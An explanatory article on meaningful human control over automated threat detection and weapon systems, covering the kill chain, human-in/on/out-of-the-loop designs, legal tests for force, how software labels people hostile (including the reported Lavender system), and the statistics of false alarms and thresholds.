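# Meaningful human control over automated threat detection and response

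## What threat detection and response systems do

A threat detection and response system senses people or objects, labels some of them as threats, and starts or recommends a forceful response, such as gunfire, a call to armed police, or adding a name to a list of people to attack. The force depends on a hostile label, the system's output that a person, vehicle or aircraft is a threat. People's role between the label and the force varies widely, and it is the subject of a long argument about "meaningful human control", the requirement that people, not only machines, determine the use of force, and not just as a formality. Governments, lawyers and campaigners dispute exactly what this requires.

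Ship and missile defences find incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft by radar and shoot them down with computer-aimed guns or interceptors. Sentry guns watch a border or perimeter through cameras and can fire at people who enter. Counter-drone systems detect small drones and jam them or bring them down. Target-recommendation software searches intelligence data and proposes people or buildings for attack. In schools, weapon detectors scan camera images or people walking through an entrance for guns and knives, and alert staff or police. Biometric watchlist systems compare a face, fingerprint or iris with stored records of wanted or suspected people and prompt an officer to stop anyone who matches.

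The oldest of these systems date from the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab developed during that war, and counts at least 89 countries with such defences. Well-known examples are the Dutch Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx, two guns that protect a ship or a base at close range. Early systems of this kind shoot mainly at projectiles, and *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observes that they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. SIPRI found that the Phalanx at sea could also fire on fast attack boats, while its land-based relative, the Centurion, could engage only projectiles in the air. SIPRI attributed the difference to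 the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

### From detection to force

Suppose an army mounts a camera, a radar and a machine gun above a guarded gate. The road to the gate runs straight for 200 metres, and a sign at the far end tells drivers to slow to 20 kilometres an hour. A car turns onto the road and approaches at 80 kilometres an hour. At that speed it will reach the gate in nine seconds.

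Those nine seconds contain six steps: sense, track, classify, decide, act and assess. Military staffs work through a similar sequence when they pick targets at short notice. The United States Department of Defense's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, which soldiers call the "kill chain". *JP 3-60* sets out what a human staff does at each step, and so what a machine must do, or leave out, when it takes over that step. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference guide, applies the same chain to defence against drones.

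Sensors take in light, heat, sound or radar reflections and produce raw data, which software uses to separate an object from its background. At the gate, this shows only that something is moving 190 metres away. Tracking software then links detections of the same object to produce a position, a speed and a likely path. The car is heading for the barrier at 22 metres a second. If a lorry passes in front of it, the software has to establish that the car that emerges is the same one. Human staffs have the same problem, and according to the Department of Defense manual, they will probably have to fix the target again if they lose track of it.

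Classification uses the track and the images to assign the label. The software compares the sensor data with a target profile, the set of sensor patterns that the system treats as marking a target. Most of the profiles in SIPRI's survey were crude. They used shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. A profile for the gate might be "a vehicle, faster than 60 kilometres an hour, heading for the barrier". That would fit a driver with a bomb, but also a driver whose brakes have failed or one looking for the base hospital with a bleeding passenger.

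(The American staff sequence puts identification earlier, in the "fix" step, before tracking begins. A gate gun has to track first, because the car's speed is most of the evidence.)

The deciding step takes the label and the current rules and produces an order to use force or hold back. A human staff does most of its work here. In the Department of Defense manual, the "target" step begins with staff checking the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Staff also consult lists of restricted targets, estimate the damage to people and things nearby, and choose a weapon before someone with the authority approves the attack. According to the manual, this can take a long time. An automated system may use a single condition instead. SIPRI's example is the landmine, which detonates if the weight on it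 lies between two values. More elaborate control software compares possible actions and picks the one that scores best against a numerical goal, as the Meteor air-to-air missile does when it works out its route to a target. According to SIPRI, both kinds do only what their programmers have set them to do. In the simple case, therefore, somebody made the decision earlier, when they wrote the condition.

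The last two steps, acting and assessment, are easy to neglect. Acting turns the order into force, whether bullets, a jamming signal or a squad of police. Under the American manual, those who engage must have received and understood the order, and identification continues throughout the engagement in case something changes, such as the driver at the gate braking hard after the first burst. Assessment uses fresh sensor data to estimate the effect, and the choice to stop or fire again depends on that estimate. According to the manual, staff generally do not recommend a second attack based on the first quick assessment, although a commander may authorise one after a confirmed miss. A gun that checked only whether the car was still moving would keep firing if the driver was dead but the car was rolling forward.

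### A person in, on and out of the loop

The gate gun can run in three ways, with the same camera, the same software and the same profile.

In the first version, a person is in the loop. The software draws a red frame around the car and sounds a tone. A guard in the gatehouse looks at the screen, and the gun fires only if the guard presses a button.

In the second version, the guard is on the loop. The gun will open fire by itself when the car comes within 100 metres, but the guard, who sees the same red frame, can press a different button to stop the gun. The car covers the first 100 metres in four and a half seconds. The system takes part of that time to detect and label the car, and the guard has the rest to stop the gun.

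In the third version, an officer switches the gun on at dusk and goes inside, and from then on everyone is out of the loop. PAX says that after a user deploys such a weapon, there is a period when it can apply force without direct human approval. The officer may not know which car the gun will hit, or when. Anews also singled out this feature of autonomous weapons in its November 2026 account of the United Nations talks on them.

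If the guard is looking the other way, the car gets through in the first version, while the gun fires in the second and third. Putting a person on the loop therefore keeps a human present but reverses the effect of inattention. It also reverses the effect of doubt, since a guard who hesitates has in practice let the gun fire.

The choice among the three is often a setting or a standing order, and outsiders may have no way to see it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a family of drones made by the American company Anduril. An Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final call on each target. That puts a person in the loop, which an inspection of the hardware alone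 would not reveal.

Settings can also change. The Pentagon has revised its targeting manual since the 2018 edition, the last one open to the public. Bloomberg saw the version approved in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg's article as published by NDTV, quotes a passage about moving from people who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The passage appears in a chapter on the future of targeting, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

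### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions which a person must approve. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override in its definition of autonomous weapons, so the second and third versions of the gate gun are autonomous weapons, but the first is not. The wording that Anews reports from the United Nations debate makes much the same distinction.

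Under the American definition, choosing a gun's targets beforehand makes it semi-autonomous only if the operator selects individual targets or specific groups of them, not a general class. An officer can meet this requirement by selecting "that white car", but a gun that fires on "any vehicle above 60 kilometres an hour" is autonomous, however carefully the officer chose the speed. In a harder case described in Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks on the basis of the original selection.

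Surveys cannot always separate systems that only advise an operator from those that can attack on their own. SIPRI found 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting as of 2017. In 50 of them, the software served as a decision aid and a person chose whether to engage, while 49 could engage targets on their own. For another 31, mostly air defences, SIPRI could establish that the software advised an operator but not whether the system could also attack without one. The mix will have changed since then.

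The distinction matters legally because most proposals for new rules concern autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so a program that only compiles a list of people to attack can fall outside it, even if every name on the list leads to a strike. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive in June 2026.

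The distinction may not matter to the person in the car. If the guard in the first version presses the button every time the red frame appears, then over a year the gun will fire on exactly the cars it would have fired on with nobody in the gatehouse, a second or two later. Approval changes the outcome only when the guard refuses, and improves it only when the refusal is right. A guard who has never refused might still do so tomorrow, when the frame settles on a school bus, and there is at least a named person who can answer for each shot. But the button alone does not ensure either of these safeguards. They depend on how much the guard can see, how long the guard has, and whether anyone expects a refusal. Even the revised American doctrine, which strongly favors speed, contains a warning, quoted by Bloomberg, against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

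### The legal tests for force

The law that governs the gun depends on where the gate is. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law (IHL) applies. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants, and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not a military one. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt.

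At the gate, distinction concerns who is in the car. Proportionality requires considering the people queuing at the barrier. Precautions might mean a spike strip, a warning light or a shot into the road. The presumption of civilian status bears directly on the label, because a speeding car leaves doubt about whether its occupants are civilians.

The tests are stricter outside armed conflict, and for police work generally. Force must be necessary, meaning that no milder means would work, and proportionate to the harm it prevents. Lethal force is lawful only against an imminent threat to life. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, permit intentional lethal use of firearms only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A police officer therefore may not shoot a driver for speeding towards an empty gate, whereas a soldier in war may shoot an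 enemy officer who is driving past and threatening nobody. Lawyers disagree about whether the law of armed conflict or the stricter policing rules should govern a military checkpoint, where the guards do not know whether a driver is a fighter.

None of these tests appears in the gun's target profile. SIPRI concluded in 2017 that recognition software applied distinction only in the crudest sense, by ignoring whatever did not match its template. Sentry guns could recognise people but could not tell civilians from soldiers, and systems at the time could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target. The only known system that could recognise surrender was Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry robot since retired, which could register arms held high. Recognition software has improved considerably since then, but Anews reports that before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, the United Nations human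 rights office was still questioning whether machines can make the complex assessments that international law requires.

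## How a machine labels a person hostile

The radar at the gate measures the car's speed and direction. The camera shows a shape the size of a family car and, in infrared, a hot engine. Whether the guards may lawfully shoot depends on other facts, such as what the driver intends and which side the driver is on. No sensor measures intent or allegiance, so software has to infer them in a series of steps, any of which can fail.

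The car can be compared with a second case, a man whom an intelligence service knows only through phone records. In both cases, the first step is to infer an object from a signal. A radar echo is interpreted as a car, and an entry in a phone company's log as a handset near a particular mast. This step can go wrong if heavy rain hides the car, or if a busy mast passes the call to another a kilometre away. The second step is to connect the object to a person. The gun's software does not establish who is driving or who is in the back seat, and the phone records describe the man only if he, rather than his brother, was carrying the handset.

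The software next interprets conduct. It turns "eighty kilometres an hour towards the barrier" into "charging the gate", and "forty calls to a militant's number" into "working with a militant", although the militant may also be the caller's landlord. It then infers purpose or status from conduct, labelling the driver an attacker and the caller a member of an armed group. The last link is time, because the label has to be true at the moment of firing, when the driver may already be braking and the caller may have left the group a year ago. If each of these five links held 95% of the time, and they failed independently, the whole chain would hold about 77% of the time.

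Engineers can test the early steps in labeling a person hostile. For example, an observer by the road can check whether a radar echo was a car. It is much harder to check whether the driver meant to attack, especially if the system's gun has killed them. A system can therefore run for years without anyone learning how often it mistook frightened drivers for attackers.

### Hostile act, hostile intent and direct participation

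Soldiers define hostility more precisely than people do in everyday speech. The United States Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other people and property under their protection. Force that directly impedes the forces' mission also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of the same kind, and under the rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. A soldier may respond to either in self-defence.

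A camera can record most of a hostile act, such as a muzzle flash or a car smashing through a barrier, but judging hostile intent means predicting what another person will decide to do. The evidence for that prediction includes a raised weapon, a fast approach or a failure to stop after a warning. Failure to stop is weak evidence unless the driver saw and understood the warning.

Civilians who directly participate in hostilities lose their protection from attack under IHL. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s non-binding *Interpretive Guidance* of 2009 proposed a test for direct participation with three conditions. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly. And the person must have designed it to support one side of the conflict against the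 other. Drone footage of a man digging beside a road at night doesn't show whether the hole is for a bomb or a water pipe, and all three conditions depend on that.

An army may attack members of an organised armed group because of their membership, even while they sleep. The ICRC limits this to people whose continuous function is to fight, which excludes a group's recruiters and accountants. The United States defines membership more broadly.

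| Legal question | What sensors can record | What someone must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | A shot, an explosion, a collision | Whether it was an accident, and whom the person was aiming at |
| Hostile intent | Speed, a raised weapon, no reaction to a warning | Purpose, and whether the person understood the warning |
| Direct participation | Digging, carrying, travelling with fighters | The causal link to military harm, and the side that the act supports |
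| Membership of an armed group | Calls, contacts, addresses, sometimes a uniform | The person's function in the group, and whether the person has left it |

### Fixed target profiles

The simplest method is to match a person to a target profile that people write in advance. In September 2025, diplomats at the United Nations talks considered defining "identification" as a match with such a profile, but the December text left the definition out. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds at least five meanings of "identification" in the talks.

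"Identify" can mean anything from detecting that an object is there to legally classifying a person or object as a lawful target. A salesman who tells an army that his gun "identifies hostile vehicles" probably means that it matches vehicles to a profile, but the army's lawyer may think he means that it determines they are lawful targets.

One advantage of a fixed profile is that anyone can read it. An officer can see that the gate gun will treat any vehicle above 60 kilometres an hour as hostile and can argue about the number. Profiles work well when few harmless things fit them, as with incoming missiles. They work badly for people, because civilians and fighters drive the same cars, walk at the same speed and have the same body temperature.

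Even a good profile describes a class, but Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object that the weapon is about to hit. He divides the duty into four steps, in which the attacker gathers information, judges its reliability, decides whether the target is lawful, and confirms that this is the target the force will hit. His example is the mobile rocket launcher. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not help anyone decide whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. Similarly, an officer at the gate might have excellent evidence that most cars that race towards the barrier carry bombs, but no evidence about the particular car approaching.

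The duty covers only what is feasible, so a wrong label is not automatically a breach. The standard in NATO doctrine, which Sari quotes, is "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective. A profile match might provide that certainty for a missile. For the car, it shows only the speed, and someone else must determine whether the car is a valid military objective.

### Learned classifiers

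Developers build a learned classifier from examples instead of writing the profile themselves. They collect, for instance, thousands of images marked "rifle" or "no rifle", and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs agree with the marks. It then gives each new image a score, and people choose the threshold above which the score counts as a detection. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift in military decision support from hand-written rules to training on data. It describes models that pick out soldiers, weapons and vehicles in live sensor feeds. It also describes platforms such as Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines images with other sources and, according to the paper, searches text for clues to hostile actors' intent. The paper cautions that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

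A classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data. That is reasonable for rifles, because people mostly agree on whether a clear photograph shows one. But a "hostile" label can only record somebody's earlier judgement about a person, and the classifier will copy that judgement along with its mistakes. If an army trained its software on images of people it had previously attacked, the software would learn to find people whom that army tends to attack.

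The software may also learn coincidences in its training data. Suppose most of the car bombs in the training footage were in white saloons filmed at dusk. A white saloon travelling at 40 kilometres an hour at dusk might then score highly, and the officer at the gate would have no written condition to explain why. Developers can look for such shortcuts by testing the software on footage from other places and times, but they still need a reliable record of which drivers were hostile, and that is hard to get in a war.

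### Signature strikes and patterns of life

The third method uses weeks or months of a person's behaviour instead of a single image. Intelligence staff call this a "pattern of life", meaning where the person goes, when, and with whom.

From about 2008, the US Central Intelligence Agency carried out "signature strikes" with drones in Pakistan, attacking people whose names it did not know because their behaviour matched that of militants. Human analysts made most of these judgements, so the strikes are evidence about inferring hostility from behaviour, not about any particular software. The New York Times reported in 2012 that State Department officials had complained that the CIA's criteria were too lax. According to the same report, the government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. Under that rule, officials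 would record hardly any errors, no matter whom the strikes killed.

On 17 March 2011, a drone attack at Datta Khel in Pakistan killed about 40 people at an open-air meeting. Pakistani officials and survivors said that elders had gathered to settle a dispute over a mine. American officials, speaking anonymously, said that the dead were militants. From the air, a meeting of elders and a meeting of militants would both have looked like a group of men, some of them armed, sitting in a circle.

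The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined the reported signatures one by one in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013). He thought some that involve hostile conduct, such as transporting weapons for the enemy or training in an enemy camp, could establish a lawful target. He thought others could not, including being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity or keeping company with militants, which are matters of demographics and acquaintance.

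Software can search for links between people on a much larger scale. In 2015 The Intercept published slides from the National Security Agency about a program called SKYNET, which searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and made calls like al-Qaeda couriers. One slide named Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a member of al-Qaeda. He denied it. A reporter who interviews militants travels to where they live and phones people who know them, so his phone records can resemble a courier's. The slides do not show what, if anything, the agency did with Zaidan's score.

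### Lavender

The most detailed public account of a scoring system concerns Lavender, an Israeli intelligence tool. The magazines +972 and Local Call published Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) in April, six months after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel and Israel went to war in Gaza. The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in that war. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of it. The Israeli military denies the article's central claims.

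The officers said that Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The software compared people with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham cites examples of what might raise a rating from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing one's phone every few months and often changing address. People who have fled their homes in a war also change phones and addresses. The book does not mention Lavender, so the software may not use these signs.

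In an interview, Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identified the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers have a list of known militants, but no list of people who are known not to be militants, only a large population about whom they have established nothing. In a standard version, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, the software first estimates *g*, the probability that a person with certain features is on the list. The probability that the person is a militant is then

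*f* = *g* / *c*

where *c* is the share of all militants who are on the list. If *g* is 0.1 and the list covers a fifth of all militants, the person has a 50 per cent chance of being one. If the list in fact covers two-fifths, the chance is 25 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the militants on the list are a random sample of all militants. Whether Lavender uses this version is not public, but the assumption would be doubtful in Gaza. B., a senior officer quoted in Abraham's article, said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The militants it knew about would then have been disproportionately senior, and nobody could have been confident about *c*.

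According to a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, the team also used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, in the training data. The officers said the software then sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a militant's old phone. B. attributed most of the mistakes to phones that a target had given to a son, an older brother or some other man. In those cases, the software may have scored the phone's history correctly but attached the score to the wrong person.

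On days without enough targets, B. said, officers also lowered the threshold for attack, under pressure from superiors who wanted more. Whether a person was a target could therefore depend on how many other targets the army had left that day. At its peak the system produced 37,000 potential human targets, but the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. A broader definition put more police and civil defence workers on the list.

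The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. The sample's 10 per cent error rate can't be applied to all 37,000 marked people to get 3,700 errors, because the rate would have risen whenever officers lowered the threshold. "Affiliated" is also a looser standard than having a fighting function, so some people the staff counted as correctly marked may still have been civilians under IHL.

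B. described spending about 20 seconds on each name and handling dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, which he could do by listening to the voice. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice indicated a mistake. This check would not catch a man the software had marked by mistake. B. defended relying on statistics, saying he trusted them more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that in wartime nobody could spend an analyst's time on every junior militant.

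Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, where the air force could bomb him. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, so a strike on a wrongly labeled man could also kill his household.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses military advantage and expected civilian harm case by case. It also rejected outright any claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in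 their homes.

The accounts conflict most directly over whether Lavender makes predictions. Abraham has evidence on this that does not depend on anonymous sources. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, whom Abraham calls "Col. Yoav", described a tool that finds dangerous people by their resemblance to known militants. He said that the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. An account in the NZ Herald describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that uses a percentage score. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with a mere database.

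The dispute over review is harder to settle. The military's reply sets out what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate. The officers also disagree with one another. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war, but the others said the army first approved automatic use of the lists at about the end of that period. The Guardian's reporting is not a fully independent check, since Fortune (2024) reports that +972 had shared the accounts with the newspaper. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the Israeli systems.

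Later work has added testimony and analysis, but not that access. Woodcock and Rehak published a legal and technical paper on Lavender in June 2026. In September the documentary *Naza*, in which soldiers describe the army's methods, won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival. Abraham co-directed it, so it does not independently confirm his article. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), also in +972, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The lecture makes it likely that the unit scored people by their resemblance to known militants. The 90 per cent figure and the 20-second review still depend on the officers' testimony.

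### Reading intent from behaviour

Whether a person was correctly labelled hostile can often be checked afterwards at airports and borders, but rarely in war. In 2007, the United States Transportation Security Administration began a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). Specially trained officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and added up points from a list. They referred passengers with high enough totals to extra screening or to the police. SPOT was in effect a target profile that used human observers as its sensors.

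The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that SPOT had cost about $900 million. The GAO examined reviews of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years and found that people detect deception from behaviour at a rate equal to chance or slightly better, about 54 per cent. Officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, so they were unlikely to have been applying the same standard. At the 49 airports the GAO examined, about 61,000 referrals over two years led to 365 arrests, or 0.6 per cent. An arrest could be for drugs or an outstanding warrant, so even those cases are weak evidence of terrorism.

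The Department of Homeland Security had published a study in 2011 which found that SPOT picked out high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. The GAO did not accept this as proof that SPOT worked, because the data were unreliable and officers knew which passengers came from the random sample, which could have affected how thoroughly they checked them. The agency later shortened its list to 36 indicators. In 2017 the GAO found that the agency lacked valid evidence for 28 of them.

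Software might detect signs of lying that people miss. The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Volunteers answered questions from an animated border guard over a webcam, and software scored their small facial movements for signs of deception. In a test by developers at Manchester Metropolitan University, about 30 volunteers either told the truth or lied about what they had packed in a suitcase, and the software was right about three-quarters of the time. With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 60 and 90 per cent. The liars had also been told to lie and had nothing to fear if caught. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian–Hungarian border and answered 16 questions truthfully, but the software classed four of the answers as lies.

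These trials concern lying to an official, and a battlefield system might have better evidence, such as a weapon in someone's hands. But nervousness or an odd manner is poor evidence that someone is hostile, and many people in a war zone are nervous.

### Four hard cases

Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The SGR-A1 sentry robot could register raised arms, the standard gesture of surrender, but a soldier with a broken arm may instead wave a shirt, lie face down, or drop the rifle and walk. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to small drones by improvising signals to the camera, and the drones' operators have understood them and guided them across the lines. A classifier could learn more gestures, but it would need examples of surrender in smoke, in the dark and from a distance,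 and somebody would have to decide how it should treat a gesture it scored as 60 per cent likely to mean surrender.

**A wounded fighter.** The same Protocol protects anyone whom wounds have made incapable of self-defence, on the same conditions. In infrared, a wounded man lying beside his rifle looks much like a sniper, because both are warm and still. A profile for "armed man in a firing position" would fit both equally well. Watching for longer could help, since the sniper will eventually adjust his aim, but a gun that fires on the first match leaves no time for this.

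A system may correctly recognize that a farmer is carrying a rifle but wrongly infer that he is a fighter. He carries it every day because of thieves and wild dogs. If the software also looks at contacts, it may find that he has phoned a militant, who is his cousin. The rifle and the call look like independent evidence but are not, because in a farming district controlled by an armed group, nearly every man might own a rifle and know a militant. To apply the presumption of civilian status, a system would need to represent its uncertainty about whether the man is a fighter, which a high score for "rifle" does not measure.

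The guards at the gate switch on a floodlight when the car is 150 metres away. The driver, who has heard about armed robbers on this road, mistakes the light for an ambush and accelerates. The radar records the car speeding up after a clear warning, which is about the strongest evidence of hostile intent that the gun's sensors can provide.

Human guards make this mistake too. In March 2005, American soldiers on the road to Baghdad airport fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released. The shots killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer who had secured her freedom. American investigators put the car's speed at about 80 kilometres an hour and found that the soldiers had given a warning. The Italians who survived said they had been driving much more slowly and had seen no signal to stop before the shooting. An automated gun would have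 logged the car's speed and the exact time of any warning light, which would have resolved part of the dispute, but it would not have recorded what the driver saw.

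## False alarms, rare threats and thresholds

A false alarm is a harmless case labelled hostile. The gun would be acting on one if it fired on the driver who mistook the floodlight for an ambush. A miss is an attacker who reaches the barrier without being labelled hostile. Before switching the gun on, an army can use a few numbers about the traffic and the software to estimate how many false alarms and misses to expect.

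The detection rate is the share of hostile cases that the system labels hostile, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it labels hostile. The base rate is the share of all observed cases that are hostile. Together, these three rates determine the precision, which is the share of alarms that are true. A guard who sees an alarm needs to know the precision, which cannot be worked out from the detection rate alone, even if that rate is 99%.

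### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Suppose a system watches one million people, ten of whom are threats. It detects 99% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless people.

| | Labelled hostile | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless people | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The system raises about 1,010 alarms, of which about ten (just under 1%) are true, although the software correctly classifies 99.9% of the people it watches.

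Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of numbers. In words, the share of alarms that are true equals the true alarms divided by all alarms, true and false. If *d* is the detection rate, *a* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

share of alarms that are true = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *a* × (1 − *b*))

An alarm from this system is strong evidence of a threat, because a threat is 990 times as likely as a harmless person to trigger one. But the odds that the person was a threat were 1 to 99,999 before the alarm, and multiplying them by 990 raises them only to about 1 to 100.

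A better detection rate would hardly help, since the system already finds nearly all ten threats. To make half the alarms true, the developers would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000 harmless people. Alternatively, the operators could watch fewer people. If other evidence had already narrowed the million to a thousand, including all ten threats, the same software would produce ten true alarms and one false one. Similarly, a ship's missile defence encounters few harmless objects that could cause false alarms.

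Suppose an automated gun at the gate of a military base fires on any car approaching faster than 60 kilometres an hour. If 100,000 cars a year use the road, one of them carries a bomb, and one harmless driver in a thousand exceeds that speed, the gun would fire on about 100 harmless cars a year to stop one attacker. A second sensor would help only if it made different mistakes. For example, a father rushing a sick child to the base hospital would set off both a radar and a camera.

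### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold flags more attackers but also more harmless people. Schools face the same tradeoff with weapon detectors. In *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026), the safety consultant Kenneth Trump warns that turning down a detector's sensitivity reduces false alarms but risks missing guns and knives.

Decision theory offers a rule for where to put the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the car is hostile, C_F the cost of a false alarm, and C_M the cost of a miss. If the gun fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F, because the shot is a mistake only if the car is harmless. If the gun holds its fire, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Firing has the lower expected cost when

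*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_F

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. In the example of the million people, each alarm had a 0.98% chance of being true, which is just below the 1% threshold, so even someone who thought a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should not respond.

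The rule assumes that *p* is a real probability. A score of 80 out of 100 is a real probability only if about 80% of the cases with that score are hostile, and checking this requires knowing how those cases turned out. The rule also assumes that the only choices are to fire or do nothing. A steel barrier that rises in two seconds would make holding fire less dangerous, which lowers C_M and raises the threshold for shooting.

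The ratio of the costs, C_F and C_M, cannot be measured. C_F includes the death of a driver, and C_M includes the deaths of guards and people queuing at the barrier. An officer who sets the threshold at 1% accepts that the gun may kill up to 99 harmless drivers for each attacker it stops. The officer makes this moral and political decision before any of those cars arrives. Keeping the manufacturer's default is also a decision, as was lowering the threshold to produce more targets, which intelligence officers said the Israeli army did with Lavender.

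The person who sets the threshold may also bear very little of C_F. A commander will have to answer for dead guards but may never meet a dead driver's family, which is a reason to expect low thresholds. The law rules out some low thresholds. However large C_M is, it is hard to see how an army could reconcile firing at a 1% probability of a threat with the presumption of civilian status, or with NATO's standard of "reasonable certainty".

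### Why tests overstate accuracy in the field

Precision depends on the base rate, so a test with many weapons in it will produce a higher figure than real use, where weapons are rare. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector with a precision of 94.3% and a detection rate of 90.2% on 2,191 new images, of which only 444 showed no weapon. If each of the others showed one weapon, the detector made about 95 false detections, or roughly four per hundred images. At that rate, software that checked an empty corridor once a second would raise about 150 false alarms an hour. The full system also applies a stricter filter and waits for several frames to agree, which should remove many of these alarms, but the number removed cannot be calculated from the 94.3% figure.

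Detection software can also become less accurate when conditions change. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested software that learns what normal footage looks like and flags anything unusual, using four public collections of surveillance video and four standard image-recognition networks. It measured performance by AUC, which is 1 when the software ranks every unusual frame above every ordinary one and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. The software averaged 0.704 on the collection it had learned from and 0.499 on the others. The network with the best average on familiar footage lost the most on unfamiliar footage, apparently because it had learned the scene in greater detail.

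Rashidi also set the threshold to catch 90% of unusual frames and counted about 32,000 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames. He deliberately used a simple detector and counted each frame separately, so a commercial product should do better. "Unusual" in these collections can also describe events that pose little threat, such as a bicycle on a footpath.

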